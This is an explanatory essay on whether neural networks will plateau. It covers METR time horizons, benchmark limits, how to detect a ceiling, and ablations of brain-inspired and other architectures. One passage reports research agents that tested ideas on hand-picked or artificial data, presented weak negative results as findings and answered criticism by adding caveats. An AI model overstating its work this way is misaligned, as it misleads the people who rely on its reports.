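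The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

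Naam's main objection is that office work is messier than METR's tasks. Using figures published by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on real work that takes people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for vague or impossible requests. These times are more than thirty times shorter than he would expect from extrapolating METR's results. Part of the gap reflects a difference in measurement, because METR's times are for skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the field may be up to ten times faster.

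OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves with software tools) completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The odds of success (successes per failure) therefore fell from 0.85 to 0.54 as task length doubled from about three hours to six. If the odds rose by the same factor each time task length halved, agents would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 17 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure. They would still fail more than a fifth of half-hour tasks.

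Neither set of figures has levelled off. In March the same two success rates were 23 and 13 per cent. Naam is right that machines are much less dependable at work than the famous charts suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those charts predict. This slower growth is a reason to push forecasts back, but it doesn't show that growth will stop.

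#### Research that no program can mark

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, tested work that is harder to score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked it to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for computing and access to the web. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

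The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use, so they did not fail for lack of computation.

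Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers also knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But bias cannot explain everything, because the agents also sent drafts to AI reviewers, none of which recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures.

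METR found something similar in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, coding continued to improve exponentially while tasks that need judgment lagged. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

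This division would be expected if the main obstacle is that such work is hard to score in training. It is weaker evidence for a limit in the network itself. The agents might also have kept to a failing plan because they could not learn on the job, and these experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### Whether benchmarks miss the structure of intelligence

Bakshi (2026) argues in *What General Intelligence Requires* that even high scores on every benchmark would not establish general intelligence. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, lists 23 structural properties that any general intelligence would supposedly need, and benchmarks do not test for all of them. The paper examines six closely: connecting symbols to things in the world, causal reasoning, having a body, passing on culture, working within institutions and dealing with other people's incentives. The properties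 also belong to different levels of description, such as computation, evolution, law and economics, and none of them reduces to another. Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in design nor any amount of scaling alone can produce AGI.

The conclusion does not follow from irreducibility. Bakshi takes the idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed that the objects of one science can take many forms in the science below it. Money, for example, can be metal, paper or an entry in a computer, so no law of physics identifies money. Yet one flood can change harvests, prices and election results together, even though economics does not reduce to physics. Similarly, one advance in training could improve both causal reasoning and the handling of other people's incentives, even if no single theory explains both. Fodor's observation arguably supports the case for machine intelligence,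 because something that can take many forms may not need a brain.

Bakshi also defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. By that definition, a machine with this capacity would qualify whether or not it had a body, and good performance on broad enough tests would be evidence that it had the capacity. Some entries on the list look more like facts about people than requirements of intelligence. One entry treats a machine's ability to be copied and reset as a gap, although copying is among software's clearest advantages over brains. ARC-AGI-3 is also relevant to the claim about causal reasoning, because players have to discover what each action does and so learn from interventions, at least in a small artificial world.

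Bakshi's claim that the tests are narrow is better supported. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Statistical analysis has not settled what benchmarks measure either. *One Capability or Many* (2026) compared frontier models' scores on twelve benchmarks to find out whether those meant to reflect economic work measure anything besides general skill at tests. It found no separate underlying factor, but a model with several factors predicted unseen scores better than a single general index did. Current tests may therefore mix together distinct abilities, but these results do not support any particular list of 23.

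### How to recognise a plateau

A single low score cannot show a ceiling, and neither can shrinking gains, which was the flaw in Sublime's argument. Take two imaginary systems and increase the computation tenfold at each step:

| Computation | Errors with no ceiling | Errors with a ceiling at 90 per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 100 | 10% | 17.5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 13.75% |

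In both columns each gain is half the one before, but the errors approach different levels. When gains keep halving, all the future ones together equal the last one, which was 5 points in one column and 3.75 in the other. The errors are therefore heading for 0 and 10 per cent respectively. Estimating a ceiling this way requires precise measurements, since a two-point mistake in the final score would shift the estimate by four points.

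Evidence that a design has a ceiling would be scores that level off well below the maximum and stay there as engineers add parameters, data, training computation and thinking time. The plateau should also appear at several companies and on new questions, and preferably another design with similar resources would exceed it. For a human-level ceiling, the scores would also have to cluster near human performance on a test that leaves plenty of room above it. A plateau is weak evidence when only one input has increased. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as a model gets more time to think, but the next model often starts from a higher level.

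A saturated benchmark, on which the best systems score nearly 100 per cent, rules out a ceiling below the test's level for that kind of problem, but it cannot reveal one above it. Two systems of very different ability may both score 99 per cent, and the last few errors may be mistakes in the questions. METR's older tasks have this problem, which is why Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide.

Scores on other measures can level off even while models are improving. On Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbot answers, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in the last week of November 2026 and the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Yet Anthropic's models had improved since February on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 per cent and Opus 5 later scored 30 per cent. Most questions that people ask chatbots are probably too easy to show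 the difference between the models.

The loss is a better measure for detecting a plateau, because it can keep falling until it nears E. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its pretraining (the constant e raised to the power of the loss) has improved over time, and has asked other companies to do the same. Such a curve could show that pretraining had stopped yielding gains, but not which abilities had stopped improving.

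The closest scaling has come to a plateau is on ARC-AGI-1, where scores stayed at or below 5 per cent between 2020 and 2024 while models grew enormously. Scores rose when OpenAI changed how it trained its models and let them reason before answering, so the limit came from one way of training and using networks. The limit on research judgment could prove similar or more persistent. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5. If successive models do the engineering but still receive a 1 or a 2, regardless of their size or thinking time, that would be early evidence of a ceiling.

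## Designs closer to the brain and designs further from it

Scores on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's test of unfamiliar puzzles, stayed low for years until OpenAI changed how its models worked. Some researchers think the architecture should change next. If the missing-parts version of the argument is right, adding the right feature of the brain should make a network more capable. Designers of brain-inspired networks often report that it does, but a better score does not show that the brain-inspired part caused the improvement.

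### What a fair test requires

A new brain-inspired network might score 70 per cent on a test where an older network scores 60. The new network probably differs in other ways too, such as its training schedule or the time it spends on each question. To find out how much the brain-inspired part contributed, experimenters can run an ablation, in which they remove that part, keep everything else the same, and train the network again. If the network scores 69 per cent without the part, the part added one point and the other changes added nine.

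Both versions should have the same training data, number of parameters and amount of computation. Removing a module makes a network smaller, so the experimenters should replace it with an ordinary module of the same size. The amount of computation may still differ, because a module that runs ten times on each question uses ten times as much as one that runs once.

The two versions also need equally careful tuning and several training runs each, since chance can make a large difference. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, trained one small network twice with the same settings but different random seeds. The network solved 70.0 per cent of a set of hard Sudokus after one run and 84.6 per cent after the other. With only one run per design, a researcher could mistake a gap like that for an effect of the design.

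### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The brain-inspired design that researchers have tested most thoroughly in this way came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, started from three observations about the brain. Its higher areas take in information over longer periods than its lower areas, the levels work at different speeds, and feedback connections let it refine a first impression. Their network, known as HRM, has a fast module for detailed computation and a slow module for planning. Each module keeps a state, which it updates as follows:

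fast: z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

slow: z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

Here x is the encoded puzzle, z_L and z_H are the two states, and f_L and f_H are small transformers with four layers each. The fast module runs twice, then the slow module runs once, and the cycle repeats. The network computes its answer from the slow state. It can then make another pass from the current states, up to 16 passes in total. Training updates the weights after every pass.

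Wang and colleagues gave HRM a fast module and a slow one because an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle into a state that hardly changes, after which further steps achieve nothing. Each update of the slow module's state gives the fast module a new context and restarts its computation.

HRM, with 27 million parameters and about a thousand training examples, scored 40.3 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger language model, scored 34.5 per cent. A transformer of HRM's size that answered directly scored 21 per cent. But HRM differed from that transformer in having a hierarchy and in setting its own number of passes, so this comparison could not show which difference helped.

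Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the cortex of a mouse. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many independent directions a system's activity varies in:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the amount of variation in one direction. Four equal amounts of 1 give 16/4 = 4, while amounts of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 169/103, or about 1.6, because one direction dominates. After training, the ratio was about 90 in HRM's slow module and 30 in its fast one, a difference of about three times. In the mouse cortex, the ratio in higher areas is 2.25 times that in lower areas. An untrained HRM showed no such difference between its modules. Wang and colleagues rightly call this evidence correlational, since a network can share a pattern with the brain, as with grid cells, without that pattern being the cause of its performance.

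#### Removing the hierarchy

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM performed impressively for its size, scoring 32 per cent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, though it scored 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In an ablation, the team replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system. The transformer came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning, and the two were level when limited to one pass. The 5-point gap may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation than the transformer.

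The repeated passes mattered far more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one still scored more than 15 points higher than a network trained with one.

Wang and colleagues link the repeated passes to brain rhythms that control when learning occurs, so the passes could also count as brain-inspired. But Newton's method also solves equations by calculating an answer, feeding it back in and improving it, and ARC Prize compares the procedure to the Universal Transformer, an earlier design that repeats its layers. A test that removes the passes shows that repetition helps, but not that it helps because it resembles the brain.

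Despite its scores, HRM also mostly learned the particular puzzles it was tested on and acquired little general skill at solving puzzles. It receives a code number for each puzzle and learns what transformation goes with that number, so it can solve only puzzles whose codes appeared in training. Its training set included the worked examples from the test puzzles, though not the answers it had to find. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those examples alone, leaving out 560 other puzzles, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent when the other puzzles were included.

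*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) questions whether HRM works like a planner directing a worker. HRM's internal state can settle at several stable points, some of which correspond to wrong answers, and it usually stays at the first one it reaches. The slow module is supposed to keep the state from settling too early, but evidently it often fails to.

### A smaller network without the biology

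Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM and dropped its biological justification. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network. It stores two lists of numbers, one for its current answer and one for its working, like the grid and margin notes of someone solving a Sudoku. The network updates the working several times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats.

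TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters, about a quarter of HRM's. On the hard Sudokus a version with 5 million parameters scored 87.4 per cent, and HRM 55.0. Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested on the Sudokus three features that Wang and colleagues had justified by reference to the brain:

| Feature of HRM | Alternative | Score with the feature | Score with the alternative |
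|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fast and slow networks | One network for both jobs | 82.4% | 87.4% |
| Learning only from each module's last step | Backpropagation through the whole last cycle | 56.5% | 87.4% |
| Two states | One state | 87.4% | 71.9% |

The middle row is the most striking. Wang and colleagues preferred to learn from the last step partly because the brain is unlikely to store a full record of its past activity and send errors back through it. TRM comes closer to doing this, and gained 31 points. Only the two states proved useful, and the distinction between an answer and its working explains them without biology.

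*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, lists TRM as the first-prize paper. TRM can't stand in for a chatbot, however, because a design that suits one kind of puzzle may fail on another. The version that did best on Sudoku solved none of the hard mazes. A small network can also need a lot of computation. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training TRM for ARC-AGI-2 took more than 48 hours on four H100 chips, which exceeded the competition's limit. Large language models have since overtaken TRM on ARC-AGI-1 by more than 50 points.

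#### What survived further tests

Later experiments mostly support the view that the hierarchy is unnecessary. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared separate fast and slow modules with a single shared module, keeping the number of parameters equal. The shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, the separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and on predicting a simple simulation, and the two designs were almost equal on arithmetic. Training methods made a much larger difference. For instance, changing how many steps back errors were propagated during training raised accuracy on unfamiliar arithmetic problems from 18 to 71 per cent.

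Glass and colleagues removed the second state as well. Each number in their network's single state is a running average of the network's outputs:

s ← (1 − a)s + a·o

The latest output is *o*, and *a* sets how fast the average changes. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 for one step and then returns to 0, a number with *a* = 1 does the same. A number with *a* = 0.1 rises to 0.1 and then falls to 0.09, so a faint trace of the jump remains for many steps. The network's numbers change at many different speeds, and its answer comes only from the slower half.

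With the same data, parameters and computation per pass as TRM, this network reached 92.1 per cent on the Sudokus at its best, against TRM's 88.3 per cent. It also beat TRM on a set of pencil puzzles and matched it on mazes. Giving every number the same speed lowered the network's score by about 9 points by the end of training, and both runs with a single speed did worse than both runs with many. This fair comparison supports one of the ideas behind HRM, that a system should work on several timescales. Glass and colleagues think the different timescales help by stopping the network from memorising its training puzzles. Engineers have long used running averages to smooth noisy signals, so the brain is not the only possible source of the idea.

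Sapient has since applied its design to language. Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced HRM-Text, a billion-parameter model, and said it needed a thousandth of the training text that leading models use. If so, that is a large gain in sample efficiency. But *HRM-Text* (2026), the accompanying paper, describes a new architecture combined with a new training objective focused on completing tasks, so comparing the finished model with others cannot show how much of the gain came from the brain-inspired part.

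### Spikes, columns and maps

Other brain-inspired projects are promoted as ways to save energy, add abilities, or both. The two claims need separate evidence, because a network that does the same work with a tenth of the electricity is no more intelligent. The energy saving could still raise a practical ceiling if energy were the limiting factor.

Spiking networks are the clearest example of a design meant to save energy. Their units communicate by brief pulses, as most neurons do, and an inactive unit sends nothing. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built two of the largest, with 7 and 76 billion parameters, and described them in *SpikingBrain*. Their method turns each unit's activity into a count of pulses, and about 69 per cent of the counts were zero. A suitable chip could skip the zeros, but an ordinary GPU gains little from scattered zeros, so the energy savings are estimates for hardware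 the models did not run on.

*SpikingBrain* also reports that the smaller model began answering more than a hundred times sooner than a standard transformer when the input was four million tokens long. That speed came mainly from replacing ordinary attention with kinds that need less computation, a change unrelated to spikes. The model performed nearly as well as ordinary open models but somewhat worse than Qwen2.5, the transformer from which the team had converted it. It therefore started with knowledge that Qwen2.5 had acquired from trillions of words. The project shows that a large spiking model can keep most of what a transformer has learned, but it does not show what such a model could learn from scratch.

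The Thousand Brains Project aims to make machines more capable. Its founder, Jeff Hawkins, believes that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects from sensation and movement. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests Monty, a system built on this theory. A simulated sensor moves over an object and records the features at each location, such as a curved edge or a patch of red. Monty compares these features with its stored models of objects and rules out those that do not fit. When several modules examine the same object, they combine their results by voting.

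Monty learned 77 household objects and could work out how each one was turned. It also learned new objects without forgetting old ones, while a transformer trained on the same sequence forgot much of what it had learned. This result is directly relevant to continual learning, one of the strongest candidates for a missing part. But Monty largely avoids interference by storing a separate model for each object, which is easy when the things to be learned are separate, like mugs and bananas. Nobody knows whether the same method could store what an employee learns about an office, where almost every fact is connected to many others.

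A third project, from Wolfgang Maass of Graz University of Technology and colleagues in China and Italy, uses cognitive maps, which many neuroscientists think the brain uses to relate experiences, actions and goals. An earlier paper from Maass's group, *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stöckl, Yang and Maass, 2024), explains how such a map can guide action. The network represents each situation as a point and each action as a movement between points, and it learns both by predicting where an action will lead. To plan, it favours the action that points most directly at the goal. If it is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 1), the difference is (3, 0). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 3 for the action (1, 0) and 0 for the action (0, 1), so the network chooses (1, 0). The real maps have many more dimensions, which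 lets them represent non-spatial problems.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the group's newer framework in 2026. According to Columbus Post, a network based on it adapted its plans and solved new problems, and people could follow its decisions fairly easily. It learns locally, without the heavy training that large models need, so Maass expects it to run on chips that use little energy. His group is working with Intel and a start-up to put it on such chips, so the energy saving is still a prediction. Solving new planning problems is a gain in ability, but the early tests cover far fewer kinds of problems than a language model handles.

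### Designs that owe little to neuroscience

Engineers have also improved on the transformer without looking to the brain. State-space models, which borrow their mathematics from control engineering, carry a summary of the text from one token to the next. In the simplest case the update is

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

where h is the summary, x is the input, and a and b set how much of each to keep. This is nearly the same arithmetic as the running averages of Glass and colleagues, so a formula alone cannot show whether a design is brain-like. In Mamba, a well-known model of this kind that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, a and b depend on the current input, so the model can keep an important name and let a filler word fade.

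The summary has a fixed size, so generating each new token takes the same work however long the text is, but the summary cannot hold everything. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. It was close to an ideally fair test because they trained models of 8 billion parameters on the same data. The pure state-space models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse at tasks like finding a number in a phone book supplied in the input. Attention does this easily because it keeps an entry for every token.

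A hybrid with attention in only four of its 56 layers did better than either. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average, and the team expected it to generate text up to eight times faster. Companies have since built much larger hybrids, including AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.5 Large (2024), which has 398 billion parameters. Hybrids are a little closer to the brain in that they restore some of the recurrence that transformers lack, but their designers chose them because they performed well for the computing power they used.

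Other hybrids join a network to a program that reasons by exact rules. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one called AlphaGeometry. Its rule-based program derives everything that follows from a diagram. When that is not enough, a language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program tries again. The rule-based program alone solved 14 of 30 problems, and 18 with human-written hints. With the language model's additions it solved 25, close to the average gold medallist. In this case, the ablation shows that combining the two parts improved the result.

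Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, so a proof checker can provide its training signal. Together with a newer version of AlphaGeometry, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard with proofs written in ordinary language. The separate reasoning program was therefore not essential at that level, although a proof checker is still valuable when a proof is too long for people to check reliably.

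### LeCun and Sutskever

Some prominent researchers think that improving language models will not be enough. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, describes two of them. One is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who says that scaling language models will not produce human-level AI. He wants machines to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change.

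LeCun proposes the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict how every leaf on a tree will move, which is impossible and seldom useful. JEPA instead turns each scene into a compact description and predicts the next description, so it can leave out the leaves and keep an approaching car. The network can make prediction trivially easy by giving every scene the same description, and much of the research goes into preventing that.

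Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a model on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings from robots. A robot arm using the model could then move objects it had not seen before. The model predicted a description of the result of different actions, and the arm took those whose predicted description was closest to the goal's. This is much like planning with Maass's cognitive maps, though the two groups developed the approach in different ways.

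V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. It differs from a language model mainly in what it learns from and what it has to predict, so even if LeCun is right, the fault in language models may lie in the training signal rather than the network. V-JEPA 2 also trained on a million hours of video before its 62 hours of robot data, far more than a child sees. Other systems that learn outside language also rely on far more experience than a person needs. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving software has covered over 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence.

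Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a less specific claim. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says the field is now returning to research "just with big computers" (quoted by Transformer). In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he considers the central problem. His position implies that the field needs a new idea, but not that the idea should come from the brain. He criticises relying on scale alone, though he expects large computers to remain useful.

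### Whether variety will close the gap

The best historical support for these critics is the transformer, which was once a new design competing with established ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates how much it contributed to progress. Earlier research had found that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models and found that the ones they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that the improvements they didn't test added less than another factor of 10 in total.

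Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress when they compared designs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the leading recurrent network before it, grew with the amount of computation. As an invented example that resembles the real pattern, suppose it takes C¹·² units of computation for a recurrent network to match a transformer trained with C units. The transformer is then about four times as efficient at a thousand units and 63 times as efficient at a billion. By extending the measured trends to the largest models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

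This finding supports the view that architecture matters, but the less brain-like design performed better here. The result relies on a long extrapolation and measures how well models predict text, so it does not show that a transformer is better for learning during use or controlling a body.

It also complicates the usual reply to people who put their hopes in new designs, that most alternatives remain untested at the largest scale. That is true of nearly every brain-inspired system here. HRM and TRM have millions of parameters, Monty can recognize 77 objects, and the largest spiking model got its knowledge from a transformer. Results at that size, whether good or poor, are weak evidence of how a design would perform with a thousand times more computation. Someone who had tested the transformer only on small models would have thought it a modest improvement. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022)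 compared ten designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* and found that which one performed best could change with scale.

The alternatives also did not all have an equal chance. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips, and GPUs suit transformers far better than spiking networks. Companies also have good reason to train designs whose performance they can forecast. Some promising designs may therefore have gone untested for reasons unrelated to their merit, though the same would be true of many bad ones.

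The variety of designs is thus a better argument against a permanent ceiling than for the success of any particular design. Anyone who claims that neural networks as a class must stop below human level has to rule out designs that nobody has built, and the failure of one design cannot do that. Predicting that a particular brain-inspired design will succeed requires evidence that its advantage lasts as the design grows. Researchers could gather that evidence without training a full-sized model, by training the design at four or five smaller sizes, with and without its brain-inspired part, and checking whether the gap between the two versions widens, holds or disappears.
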